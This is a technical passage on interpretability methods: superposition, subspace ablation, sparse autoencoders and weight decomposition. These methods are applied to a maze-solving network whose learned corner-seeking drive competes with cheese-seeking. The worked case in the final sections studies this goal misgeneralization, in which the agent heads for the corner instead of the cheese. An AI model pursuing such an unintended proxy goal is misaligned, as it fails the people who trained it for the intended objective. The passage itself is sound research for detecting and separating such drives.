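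A network can therefore use all three features as long as they rarely appear together, but removing one feature's direction still cuts the readout of each of the other two by 25%.

### Why rare features share space

*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) traces the modern idea of superposition to early work on embeddings (lists of numbers that stand for words or other items) and connects it to compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a mostly empty signal from a few measurements. What Elhage and colleagues added in 2022 was a set of small networks in which they could watch superposition appear. Each network squeezed a list of features *x* into fewer dimensions and then tried to restore it:

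*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*)

Each column of *W* is one feature's direction, and *b* is a list of constants. Training reduced the squared errors, with more weight on the more important features.

One network had five features and two dimensions. When every feature was usually present, it gave the two most important features a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network kept four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. Without a ReLU, networks never kept more features than they had dimensions.

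Rare features can share a dimension with little error, as the simplest case shows. Suppose two features share one dimension, and each is present independently with probability *p*. The network could keep one feature and always output "absent" for the other, for an average squared error of *p*. Or it could store the features as +1 and −1, and decode positive activations as the first and negative ones as the second. This fails only when both are present and cancel out, which happens with probability *p*² and gives an error of 1 for each feature, so the average error is 2*p*². Sharing is better whenever *p* is below one half. At *p* = 0.1, the error is 0.02 with sharing and 0.1 without.

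In this example, the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. So a linear probe, which is a linear readout that researchers fit to a network's activations, can score badly on a feature that the network recovers almost perfectly.

Elhage and colleagues also put a ReLU on the middle layer, which aligns features with neurons. With ten features and five neurons, each neuron carried a single feature when features were present in at least half of inputs. When features were present in 5% to 8% of inputs, all five neurons were polysemantic and together carried eight features.

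Cheese-seeking and corner-seeking are active in nearly every maze, so by this account they are unlikely to share a dimension. They are more like the common feature in another of the toy networks. As that feature became more frequent, the other features moved away from it. But this reasoning assumes that the drives are independent, and they were not independent in training.

### What later work revised

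The largest revision concerns features that tend to occur together. In the toy networks, such features were at right angles when there was room and side by side when there wasn't. In the tightest cases, they merged into a single feature that represented both. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) studied networks that had to store which words occurred in passages of internet text. There, features that occurred together had overlapping directions that helped each other's readout. This arrangement was more common with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. It resembles the earlier example with a cosine of 0.6, where drive 1 raised drive 2's readout from 1 to 1.6. If two drives usually agree, such overlap may not harm the network, even though it prevents a clean ablation.

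Neurons can also become polysemantic when a network has enough of them to represent each feature separately. Shi and colleagues describe work from 2024 in which Lecomte and colleagues gave small models at least as many neurons as features. Random starting weights sometimes assigned several features to one neuron anyway, and noise or a penalty that favoured sparse activity then kept them there. A polysemantic neuron therefore does not show that the network has run out of dimensions.

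A drive involves computation as well as storage, and the evidence that networks compute in superposition is more mixed. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. It did better than a network that computes 50 features perfectly and leaves out the rest, which suggested that the features were sharing neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the architecture had accidentally mixed the features in the target, and that the advantage vanished without this mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the mixing and varied how training penalised errors. Under squared error, the network computed half the features and dropped the others. When they raised errors to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more, each feature used five to seven neurons and each neuron contributed to ten to twelve features.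 Ablating one neuron in this fourth-power network would probably impair ten or more functions slightly without removing any. Shi and colleagues conclude that the results depend on the task, architecture and training objective together.

### When separate neurons are cheaper

Training data also affects whether variables share neurons. In *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2025) worked out exactly when the optimal code for several variables gives each variable its own neurons. Their network has more neurons than variables. A linear map plus a constant for each neuron converts the variables into activations, which can't be negative, and a second linear map with constants recovers the variables perfectly. The optimal code meets these requirements with the smallest total of squared activations and squared weights,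 where the experimenter chooses how much the weights count.

The result follows from the constant that each neuron needs to keep its activation from falling below zero. If two variables each need a constant of 1 and sometimes reach their lowest values together, a neuron that carries both needs a constant of 2. The penalty is the square of the constant, so the mixed neuron has a penalty of 4, while two separate neurons would have a total of 1 + 1 = 2. If the variables never reach their lowest values together, the mixed neuron can use a smaller constant and may have a lower penalty than the two separate neurons.

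To state the condition for two variables *x* and *y*, measure each from its average and choose its sign so that it falls no further below the average than it rises above. The cheapest code keeps them in separate neurons if and only if, for every pair of non-zero weights *w*₁ and *w*₂,

(min(*w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y*))² + 2*w*₁*w*₂⟨*xy*⟩ > (*w*₁ min *x*)² + (*w*₂ min *y*)²

Each minimum is the lowest value in the data, and ⟨*xy*⟩ is the average of *x* times *y*. The left side is the penalty for one mixed neuron and the right side is the penalty for two separate ones, omitting the terms common to both sides. More variables add more terms of the same kinds.

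Two variables therefore belong in separate neurons whenever the data include all four combinations of their extreme values, even if the variables are strongly correlated. The most important factor is which combinations occur at all.

#### Removing corners from the data

Dorrell and colleagues checked whether the rule carries over to non-linear networks. In one task, a network received an image with a single lit pixel and had to output which of nine regions the pixel was in and which of nine positions it had within that region. When every combination was equally common, each hidden neuron specialised in one of the two answers. Removing combinations from a corner of the range, such as the lowest regions with the lowest positions, made the neurons increasingly mixed. Removing combinations along the diagonal, or repeating some of them to make the answers correlated, had much less effect. Without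 the constraints that kept activations non-negative and penalised large activations and weights, neurons mixed the two answers even when the answers were independent.

In another experiment, closer to the maze, networks moved around a 3×3 grid and had to track their own position and their displacement from a reward. In some rooms the reward could be anywhere, and in others it was always in one of two places. The networks kept position and reward in separate neurons unless the reward was limited to two places in every room, in which case neurons responded to both.

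A neuron can also appear to respond to several variables when it responds to only one. In networks that had to track three objects with correlated positions, each neuron responded to one object. When an analysis left out the third object, the neurons that responded to it appeared to respond to the other two. A neuron that seems to contribute to both cheese-seeking and corner-seeking might likewise be responding to a third variable correlated with both, such as how far the open path runs towards the top of the maze.

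### Noise that favours separate wiring

The type of noise added during training can also affect whether neurons specialise. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025) trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to calculate four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output, while adding random noise to the neurons. Noise of a constant size left the four calculations mixed together, while noise that grew with a neuron's activation separated them into four clear groups.

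Constant noise has the same effect as a penalty on squared weights. That penalty doesn't change when a layer's directions are rotated off its neurons, so it doesn't push the network to undo a rotation like the one in the first example. When noise grows with activation, every active neuron sends extra noise to all the outputs it feeds, so removing unneeded connections reduces the noise in those outputs. Qian and colleagues turned this into an ordinary training penalty that multiplies each neuron's squared activation by its squared outgoing weights. The penalty also produced separate groups. It worked better with ReLU neurons than with neurons whose output levels off for large inputs.

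Dropout also creates noise that grows with activation, and it separated the functions too. That may be another reason, besides near-copies, why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable.

With this method, the number of training examples needed for separate wiring grew exponentially with the number of functions, because a network must be trained on enough similar inputs to learn that an output does not depend on a particular input. When the task required combining two of the four functions at the end, the network kept all four separate until its last layer. Two drives could likewise be separate through most of a network and share wiring only near the output.

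### Drives that always agreed in training

Neither theory was built for learned drives, so applying them to the maze is an inference. Let *x* be how far a move helps the network towards the cheese and *y* how far it helps towards the corner, with both ranging from −1 to 1 around an average of zero. If every training maze had satisfied both drives together, *x* and *y* would always have been equal. With *w*₁ = 1 and *w*₂ = −1, the sum *w*₁*x* + *w*₂*y* is then always zero, so the left side of the condition is −2⟨*xy*⟩, which is negative, while the right side is 2. The condition therefore fails, and the most efficient code mixes the two variables. It would still fail if *x* and *y* sometimes differed by up to 0.5, as long as they remained positively correlated, because the left side would be below 0.25.

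This prediction is uncertain because the theory assumes that a network must preserve both variables. A network that earns full reward by tracking either one does not need to keep both. It might learn only one drive, or a single combined feature like the collapsed ones in the toy networks.

The cheese and the corner were not always in the same direction during training either. Once the network had entered the 5×5 block at the top right, the cheese could lie below it or to its left while the corner lay above and to the right. The missing combinations therefore did occur, but probably in a small share of moves. Dorrell and colleagues tested a similar case, in which one of the four extreme combinations made up only 1% of the data. The best code kept the variables separate when errors were penalised heavily, and mixed them when the penalty was small enough to ignore the rare combination. The outcome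 in the maze may likewise depend on how much those last few moves affected the reward. The experiment with the rooms suggests adding some training mazes with the cheese far from the corner as a remedy.

The prediction, even if it is right, applies only to individual neurons. In Dorrell and colleagues' theory, a linear readout can still recover every variable perfectly from the mixed neurons. So if two drives always agreed in training, an experimenter might fail to separate them by ablating neurons or channels one by one, but still be able to separate them by finding the right directions in activation space.

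## Looking for separate subspaces instead of separate neurons

If two drives share neurons but use different directions, an experimenter has to find those directions before ablating anything. Saha and colleagues developed a way to do this for any two functions of a network. They search for a linear map that sorts a layer's activations into blocks, ablate one block at a time, and check whether the results form a double dissociation.

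### Three levels of modularity

Let *h* be the list of a layer's activations and Q a square matrix. The map gives new coordinates

*z* = Q*h*

which Saha and colleagues divide into a block for function A, a block for function B, and a residual block for everything else. The residual block is necessary because a layer nearly always carries information that belongs to neither function.

They try three kinds of map, each more permissive than the one before:

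1. A *permutation* only reorders the neurons. It can separate the functions only if they use different neurons, which Saha and colleagues call unit-level modularity.
2. An *orthogonal map* rotates or reflects the activation space without changing lengths or angles. It can separate functions that use perpendicular subspaces (orthogonal modularity).
3. An *invertible map* can also stretch and shear the space, so it can separate subspaces that meet at other angles (linear modularity).

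The overlapping directions from the previous section, *u* = (1, 0) and *v* = (0.6, 0.8), show what the most permissive kind adds. With drive strengths *a* and *b*, the activations are *h*₁ = *a* + 0.6*b* and *h*₂ = 0.8*b*. Removing everything along *u* cost drive 2 36% of its readout. An invertible map can recover the two strengths instead:

*a* = *h*₁ − 0.75*h*₂ and *b* = 1.25*h*₂

Setting *a* to zero and reversing the map gives (0.6*b*, 0.8*b*), which is drive 2 exactly as it was.

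This freedom needs a limit, because an invertible map could pull apart two almost identical directions by magnifying the difference between them. Saha and colleagues therefore restrict the map's condition number, which is its greatest stretch divided by its smallest. The map in the example has a condition number of 2 and pulls apart two directions that start 53° apart. With a condition number of 10,000, a map could do the same for directions as little as a hundredth of a degree apart.

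### Training the map and ablating a block

For networks that perform known tasks, Saha and colleagues train the map together with two linear readouts. One readout must produce the correct outputs for task A from block A alone, and the other those for task B from block B alone. Training therefore favors blocks that are *sufficient* for their tasks.

The ablation then tests whether the network needs each block. Saha and colleagues ran this test in recurrent networks. At every time step, they applied the map, set one block to zero, reversed the map, and let the network continue. They measured accuracy on 500 new trials of each task.

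To summarise the results, they use the **double dissociation index**:

DDI = max( min(sel₁, sel₂) − max(col₁, col₂), 0 )

Here sel₁ is the drop in task 1's accuracy from ablating its own block, and col₁ is the collateral drop from ablating the other task's block. In the notation of the earlier table, the index is max(0, min(E₁(A), E₂(B)) − max(E₁(B), E₂(A))).

A positive index rules out a resource artefact, but either ablation may still cause collateral losses. An index of 0.4 can come from selective losses of 0.8 with collateral losses of 0.4, or from selective losses of 0.4 with no collateral loss.

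One of their experiments shows how the index works. Ten networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour at the same time, along with a signal that specified which one to report. Each decision had two possible answers. Average accuracies with an invertible map were:

| Ablated | Motion accuracy | Colour accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion block | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour block | 0.846 | 0.558 |

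The selective losses are 0.364 and 0.314, and the larger collateral loss is 0.036, so the index is 0.314 − 0.036 = 0.278. A perfect dissociation would score only 0.372 here, rather than approaching 1 as Saha and colleagues describe, because a network that guesses still gets half the answers right. Index values from tasks with different chance levels are therefore not directly comparable.

### Results in recurrent networks

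In the main experiment, each network had 256 neurons and had learned 11 tasks. Yang and colleagues had earlier found that such networks develop specialised groups of neurons when they use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, but not when they use tanh, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. Saha and colleagues reproduced this by comparing how much each neuron's activation varied during two of the tasks. By their criterion, 74% of neurons in the softplus networks were specialised for one task or the other, compared with 30% in the tanh networks.

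In one of these tasks, the network must respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the other, it must report which of two stimuli is stronger. According to Saha and colleagues, the tasks have no computational requirements in common. The index for this pair was:

| How the blocks were chosen | Softplus | Tanh |
|---|---|---|
| Most specialised neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal map | 0.73 | 0.37 |
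| Invertible map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Searching for a better assignment of neurons raised the index in the tanh networks only to 0.08. A rotation reveals separate parts for the two tasks in these networks, but an experimenter who ablated neurons would have concluded that there were none.

These values are higher than they look because their maximum is below 1. Saha and colleagues count a response as correct if it is within 36° of the target, so random responses would be right one time in five. The intact networks scored above 95%, so reducing one to guessing lowers its accuracy by about 0.75 to 0.80. The softplus networks are close to that maximum, and the tanh networks reach about three-fifths of it.

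The table also shows that the search can miss the best map. Every orthogonal map is invertible, so the best invertible map must score at least 0.73 in the softplus networks. A low index may therefore mean that the search failed, especially when the map has many adjustable numbers.

The motion and colour experiment resembles the maze more closely than the two tasks in the table do, because motion and colour evidence arrive together, as the cheese and the corner do at a decision square. The tasks in the table never occur on the same trial, and the network receives a signal that identifies the current task. This signal alone could push the activations into different subspaces. In the motion and colour networks, neither neurons nor orthogonal maps gave an index much above zero at any of six block sizes from 2 to 50 dimensions. Only invertible maps separated the two functions, and they needed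 blocks of about 15 dimensions to do it well.

The same experiment shows a limit of linear probes. Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted the motion evidence and the single direction that best predicted the colour evidence. Each explained over three-quarters of the variation in its kind of evidence, and the two were nearly perpendicular. Yet removing either direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. A probe could similarly find a direction that carries information about the cheese but that the network doesn't rely on to reach it.

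### Retrieval in vision and language models

Saha and colleagues also looked for separate subspaces in models that other researchers had trained. For vision, they compared an image's content with its artistic style. They trained the map to place images of the same scene close together in the content block and images in the same style close together in the style block. The test set had 100 photographs, each redrawn in the styles of 100 paintings.

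They then found each image's 99 nearest neighbours in each block. In Swin-Base, an image transformer, a permutation gave almost no separation, since the style block contained only 1.1 times as many same-style neighbours as the content block. The ratio was 7.2 with an orthogonal map and 16.1 with an invertible map. The corresponding ratios for same-content neighbours were 1.0, 2.6 and 5.3. Most other vision models showed the same pattern, but none of the maps separated style well in the ResNet family.

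The language experiments compared syntax with meaning. In Pythia-410M, the meaning block was 67% as accurate as the syntax block at retrieving sentences with matching structure under a permutation, but only 6% as accurate under an invertible map.

All the vision and language results are based on retrieval. Saha and colleagues did not remove a block from any of these models and test what the model could still do, although the paper's abstract describes these functions as dissociating "under subspace ablation". They call such a test a natural next step. The results so far show that two kinds of information are available in different subspaces, but not that the model uses them separately.

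Retrieval may also exaggerate the advantage of invertible maps, because they can stretch the directions within the content block that distinguish scenes and shrink the others. This changes which images are closest without changing the subspace. Ablation avoids this problem because setting a block to zero removes the same subspace however the map scales its coordinates.

### Does the map find the separation or create it?

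A map for 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable numbers. With that much freedom, it might be able to make any network look modular.

Saha and colleagues first tested whether flexibility alone could produce the result. For each of the ten motion and colour networks, they generated 100 random maps that stretched the space by the same amounts as the trained map but in random directions. They also trained five maps per network after shuffling the correct answers:

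| Map | Average index |
|---|---|
| Trained on the true answers | 0.261 |
| Random, with the same stretching | 0.0009 |
| Trained on shuffled answers | 0.010 |

No random or shuffled map did as well as the true map for its network. Shuffling the content and style labels in Swin-Base also reduced the retrieval ratios to about 1.

These controls show that a flexible map does not automatically produce a double dissociation on new trials. However, the shuffled control is easy to pass. Shuffled answers contain no pattern that would hold on new trials, so training on them does not steer the map towards directions that the network uses. Ablating the resulting blocks will probably do little harm to either task, and without selective damage the index will be near zero. The controls therefore leave open the possibility that a flexible map trained on the *true* answers can split one shared mechanism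 in two.

Testing that suspicion requires cases where the correct answer is known and the functions overlap. Saha and colleagues provide some evidence of this kind. They paired the task of reporting the stronger stimulus with a version that adds a delay between the stimuli, and with one in which the network must ignore a second set of stimuli. Even with the best block size and condition number for each pair, the index never exceeded 0.052. They also tried to separate the exact content of handwritten digit images from the digit shown. The map failed to separate them, as it should, because the content determines the digit.

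These tests are more convincing than the shuffled ones, but in most of them one function includes nearly everything the other needs. Ablating the shared part then harms both, so the index would be zero even if the larger function's extra part could be removed cleanly. The tests don't show what the method does when two functions share half of what they need.

For a maze network, an experimenter could add a test with a known answer by randomly dividing mazes into two groups and treating cheese-seeking in each group as a separate behaviour. The same drive operates in both groups, so any dissociation in new mazes would be an artefact. The experimenter could then divide the mazes by whether the cheese is on the left or right. A dissociation there would show that the method can separate two cases handled by one drive, as weight masks did with the two sums.

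The reported values are also best cases. During training, Saha and colleagues kept the version of the map with the largest total selective losses, a quantity closely related to the index. The figures of 0.70 and 0.47 for invertible maps are the highest across all the block sizes and condition numbers they tried, so a typical setting would score lower. This selection can't account for the main result, because they found almost nothing for the overlapping tasks using the same search.

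Some maps in the vision experiments had condition numbers around 10,000. Such a map may have magnified a tiny difference between two nearly identical subspaces, or it may only have rescaled coordinates inside a block, which would be harmless for ablation. Measuring the angle between the two subspaces would distinguish these cases.

### What the residual block contains

In the motion and colour networks, ablating the residual block lowered accuracy from 0.872 to 0.724 on motion and 0.720 on colour. The two functions therefore dissociate, even though both also depend on activity outside their own blocks. In the digit experiment, where training never used style, style retrieval was best from the residual block (0.449), but the other two blocks scored 0.331 and 0.346, so style information was spread over all three.

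Saha and colleagues conclude that the residual contains information that is "shared or redundant". Shared information that both functions need, such as the signal that says which evidence to report, would limit how independent the functions are. Redundant copies may keep a function working after its main block is ablated. Ablating the residual together with each block could help distinguish these cases, but Saha and colleagues ablated the blocks only one at a time. The test would also need to measure logit differences, because ablating the motion block alone already reduces motion accuracy to near chance.

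### Features from sparse autoencoders

Unlike Saha and colleagues' method, a **sparse autoencoder** does not require the experimenter to name two functions in advance. It is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary, which usually contains many more directions than the layer has dimensions. Researchers call these directions features, and can ablate one by subtracting its contribution from the activations.

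*Sparse Autoencoder Feature Unlearning is Shallow* used this method to separate two abilities in the language model Gemma 3. Ablating one French-specific feature suppressed the model's production of French but left its comprehension of French and its general reasoning intact. This is a single dissociation, so it could in principle reflect a difference in difficulty between the tasks. The paper concludes that such ablations change what a model generates but not its underlying knowledge. That may be enough for someone trying to remove a drive, since a drive is an influence on behaviour. But a maze network that no longer heads for the cheese might still represent where the cheese is, and later training could make the network use that information again.

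Sparse features also complicate ablation because the dictionary never reproduces the activations perfectly, and whatever it misses stays in the network when an experimenter ablates a feature. The missing part can be large. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that replaced the activations of one GPT-4 layer with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features. The altered model performed only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training computation.

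Another fault is feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary replaces one broad feature with several narrow ones. A cheese feature might split into features for cheese in different regions of the maze. Ablating one of them would affect only some mazes, which could make the drive look weak or widely distributed. The experimenter would need to find all of these features and ablate them together.

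In 2024, several researchers who later worked on decomposing weights proposed a different set of directions, the *Local Interaction Basis*. It discards directions that do not affect later layers, then chooses the remaining ones so that each interacts with as few directions in the next layer as possible. In small networks trained on modular arithmetic and image classification, it found sparser interactions than principal component analysis, a standard method that picks the directions along which activations vary most. In language models it did not substantially improve sparsity or interpretability, and the researchers concluded that it was not yet applicable to large language models. They did not use it to separate two behaviours. Because it is a basis, it has no more directions than the layer has dimensions, so it can't give every feature its own direction when there is superposition.

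### Decomposing the weights

Unlike the methods above, which divide up a network's activations, *parameter decomposition* divides up the weights that compute them. Apollo Research's *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a version that looks for components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any single input. To reduce the computation needed, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) split each weight matrix into *rank-one subcomponents*, each of which reads the activations along one direction and writes the result along another. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can represent computations in superposition.

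Bushnaq and colleagues, in a project based at the interpretability company Goodfire, extended this to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. An auxiliary network learns to estimate how important each subcomponent is for each input. Training then requires the model's output to stay nearly the same when any combination of the unimportant subcomponents is wholly or partly ablated. There are too many combinations to try them all, so training uses random ones and ones that an optimiser selects to change the output as much as possible.

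This builds joint ablation into the definition of a component. If two subcomponents push the output in opposite directions and cancel out, ablating both leaves the output unchanged. The method still counts both as important, because ablating either one alone changes the output.

The model used about 10,000 subcomponents in total and an average of 205 per token. In the attention layer that the researchers examined closely, most subcomponents were spread over several heads, so ablating whole heads would have mixed their functions. The method also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in regular use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000.

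#### Two subcomponents that close a bracket

One of their examples provides all four runs needed to calculate an interaction. After an opening angle bracket and the text "u,v", the model predicts a closing angle bracket. Bushnaq and colleagues ablated two subcomponents that contributed strongly to this prediction, one in layer 2 and one in layer 3. The log odds below are the logarithm of the bracket's probability divided by the probability of everything else:

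| Ablated | Probability of the bracket | Log odds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.547 | 0.19 |
| One subcomponent | 0.158 | −1.67 |
| The other | 0.243 | −1.14 |
| Both | 0.046 | −3.03 |

On the log-odds scale the interaction is only about +0.03, so the effects of the two subcomponents almost exactly add. On the probability scale it is −0.19, which by itself might suggest that one subcomponent depends on the other. Both serve the same prediction, so this is a case of two parts of one mechanism with almost no interaction on the log-odds scale. The damage was fairly specific, because the model shifted probability to other delimiters, as if it still represented the need to close something.

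#### Ablations that the decomposition does not survive

The requirement that unimportant subcomponents can be ablated in any combination is only partly met. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the damage with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. When an optimiser searched for a harmful combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents, the divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. Setting every weight matrix in the model to zero gave 67.2. Ablating subcomponents that each seem irrelevant can therefore severely damage the output when they are removed together. The researchers argue that complete robustness may not be desirable, since an optimiser can exploit random noise in unused parts of the network, but they would like more than they achieved.

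They also show why a small sufficient set can be misleading. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Keeping only six subcomponents raised this to 0.895, but when the optimiser could partly restore the others, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six don't account for the prediction on their own, because many of the others normally help to suppress alternatives. The same criticism applies to the weight masks described earlier.

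#### Separating two completions

Parameter decomposition has come closest to a double dissociation in Vigouroux and Sharkey's *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026). They decompose only the parts of a model that process chosen inputs and leave the rest in one large catch-all component. Their inputs were two common lines of Python code, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which a 12-layer model correctly completes with "np" and "pd".

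The decomposition found 248 subcomponents. When Vigouroux and Sharkey ablated each one separately, some affected only the "np" completion, some only "pd", and some both. Ablating the subcomponents that affected only one completion could completely suppress it, with almost no change in the model's predictions on other text. They also matched "np" subcomponents with "pd" subcomponents and swapped the directions that each pair wrote to. For both pairs they tried, the model then completed "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". Swapping is a stricter test than ablation because it should produce a particular new behaviour, which general damage to the model would be unlikely to do.

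The clean result depended on including ordinary text in the decomposition. When Vigouroux and Sharkey used only the two target lines, the subcomponents still reproduced the completions, but ablating them disrupted the model on unrelated text. The two lines constrain a subcomponent only in the directions they activate, so it can have arbitrary effects on text that activates other directions.

Even these two simple completions shared many subcomponents. In a smaller model, a joint decomposition of both lines gave 77 subcomponents, of which 18 matched only the separate decomposition for "numpy", 19 matched only the one for "pandas", and 32 matched both. In another experiment, 1,638 subcomponents processed CSS, the language that controls the appearance of web pages. Many were also active elsewhere, so only selected subcomponents that were specific to CSS were ablated. This harmed the model's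 predictions on CSS and left its predictions on other languages unchanged.

Vigouroux and Sharkey caution that short memorised sequences are a relatively easy target and that the method may miss redundant mechanisms. If either of two mechanisms can produce a behaviour, the decomposition needs to identify only one. The other can end up in the catch-all component, where it could still act as a backup.

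#### Larger models

A matrix can usually be split into rank-one subcomponents in many ways, and the weights alone don't determine which split reflects the model's computations. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, address this by learning sparse features and weight subcomponents together, with each feature switching one subcomponent on or off. They also train the subcomponents to reproduce the matrix's output, instead of relying on changes in the model's final output.

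They tested this on one matrix in each of three models, the largest with 8 billion parameters. To measure interpretability, they showed a language model four examples that activated a subcomponent and one that didn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. For Gemma-2-2B, the language model succeeded 62% of the time with their subcomponents and 20% of the time, no better than chance, with those from Bushnaq and colleagues' method. In GPT-2, they recovered subcomponents for several known steps in the circuit that supplies the right name, including detecting repeated names and copying the remaining one.

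However, Cao and colleagues left out the part of training that prepares subcomponents for ablation in any combination, because its effects in their tests were mixed or negative. Their subcomponents may be easier to interpret, but anyone using them to test whether two drives are separable would have to measure the interactions directly.

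## A worked case: cheese-seeking and corner-seeking in a maze network

The maze examples in earlier sections mostly used invented numbers, but researchers have experimented on the real network. Langosco and colleagues trained 15 versions of it, each with the cheese confined to a different-sized block at the top right, from 1×1 to 15×15 squares. Mini and colleagues focused on the 5×5 version, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. They learned a good deal about the cheese drive and much less about the corner drive.

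### Predicting which way the network will go

Mini and colleagues ran the network in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and the cheese outside the 5×5 block. Always guessing that the network would reach the cheese was right 71.4% of the time. A regression was right 82.4% of the time on held-out mazes, using three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

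The network was less likely to go to the cheese as each distance grew. The distance from the cheese to the corner mattered most, since dropping it lowered the accuracy to 75.9%. Dropping either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point, but those two are strongly correlated, so each can partly replace the other. The effect of straight-line distance is odd, because a network that simply planned the shortest route would be affected only by the number of steps.

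In mazes without inner walls, too, adding cheese changes the network's moves near the cheese but barely changes them far away. Yet a linear probe on the activations of almost any layer can detect whether the maze contains cheese, even when the network is at the other end of the maze.

These patterns show that the network's choice depends on the maze, but not that it has two separate drives, because a single calculation that scores every square could also produce them.

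### Eleven channels that track the cheese

Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels halfway through the network had high activations at the position of the cheese. When they set a single activation in one of these, channel 55, to a high value, the network often headed for the corresponding place in the maze. This worked less well for places far from the path to the top-right corner. They also tested the network in dozens of mazes with channel 55 zeroed. Cheese-seeking became slightly but reliably weaker, and nothing else seemed to change. That looks like a selective deficit, though they judged it by eye.

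They tested all 11 channels together by resample ablation in 200 mazes. The network's most likely move at the decision square changed in 40% of mazes when the replacement activations came from a maze with the cheese in a different place, and in 11% when they came from another maze with the cheese in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the position of the cheese. However, the replacement inserts a false position as well as removing the true one, so the 40% does not measure how much cheese-seeking depends on these channels. Using activations from the same maze without any cheese would come closer to removing the true position without adding a false one.

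A second experiment compared these channels with 11 random ones. It measured how much resampling changed the probabilities of the network's moves, averaged over every open square in 30 mazes:

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 random channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese matters only when the cheese-tracking channels are resampled, as expected. But resampling them changed the moves by 0.88% even when the cheese stayed in the same place, and moving it added only 0.38 percentage points. By this measure, most of the disruption did not depend on the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues would have expected moving the cheese to have a larger effect if the channels carried only its position. They suggest they may have picked channels with unusually large effects of every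 kind. The average also includes many squares that offer no real choice of move, so it can hide large changes at a few important squares.

The 11 channels are probably not the whole cheese drive. In mazes without cheese, Mini and colleagues edited the channels to mark a target square and measured the network's typical probability of making each correct move along the direct path there. In 13×13 mazes this averaged 0.647 with an edit to channel 55 and 0.695 with edits to all 11 channels. Placing real cheese on the square raised it further, so they concluded that other, unidentified parts of the network also respond to cheese. The difference may instead arise because an artificial activation imitates a real one poorly, but any unidentified parts could act as backups for the 11 channels.

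### A belief or a motivation?

Mini and colleagues first described these channels in an online post, where a reader questioned whether channel 55 was part of a motivation. Moving the cheese most obviously changes the network's belief about the cheese's location, and the channel might only record that belief.

Alexander Turner, who supervised the project, replied that "cheese-seeking motivation" was shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the network to a location that tracks the cheese's position. He argued that any motivation must eventually break down into simple operations that don't look like motivation by themselves. Peli Grietzer, another member of the team, added that different cheese-tracking channels seemed to encourage cheese-seeking under slightly different conditions, so each might feed into a different cheese-seeking computation. The reader accepted that motivations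 have simpler parts but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a more capable agent, and Turner shared that doubt.

Turner's reply settles the question partly by definition, while Grietzer's can be tested. Ablating channels 55 and 42 should weaken cheese-seeking in different mazes if the channels lead into different computations, but the effects should follow the same pattern across mazes if the channels are copies of one belief. Edits to the two channels had different effects, which favours Grietzer's view.

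Other evidence favours the reader's interpretation. Mini and colleagues recorded the activations halfway through the network in a maze with cheese and in the same maze without it, then subtracted the second set from the first to get what they called the *cheese vector*. When they subtracted this vector from the activations at every step, the median probability of moving towards the cheese at a decision square fell from 0.81 to 0.03. In many mazes the network behaved as if the cheese were not there, though in a few it did not. Adding the vector had almost no effect. This makes sense if the vector encodes the presence of cheese in a certain place, because a network that already detects the cheese gains nothing from a second copy of that information.

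The answer matters for separability because a network might have one mechanism that moves the agent towards targets and separate detectors for each kind of target. Ablating the cheese detectors would then remove cheese-seeking and leave corner-seeking intact. That would be enough for an engineer who wanted to remove only cheese-seeking, but the two behaviours would still share that movement mechanism.

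### Late channels that serve both drives

There is some evidence for a shared mechanism of this kind near the output. *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* describes channels in the last convolutional layer that indicate a direction. The network nearly always goes up when the activations in channel 121 have a high sum, and right when those in channel 73 do.

In mazes like those in training, these directions lead to the cheese. In other mazes they often lead to the corner. Among decision squares with a high total in channel 73, right was the way to the cheese in 98% of the training-like mazes but only 33% of the others. The network went right in 98% of both. (The comparison is not perfectly fair, because decision squares in training-like mazes tend to be closer to the cheese.)

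An ablation confirmed that channel 121 influences the moves. In 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom-right corner, zeroing the channel raised the share in which the network found the cheese from 40% to 52%, an ablation effect on cheese-seeking of about −12 points. The channel seems to belong to neither drive and to carry whichever direction the earlier layers favour. The negative effect alone would suggest that it belongs to the corner drive, but the route to the cheese seldom led upward in these mazes. With the cheese at the top left, the same ablation would probably have reduced cheese-seeking.

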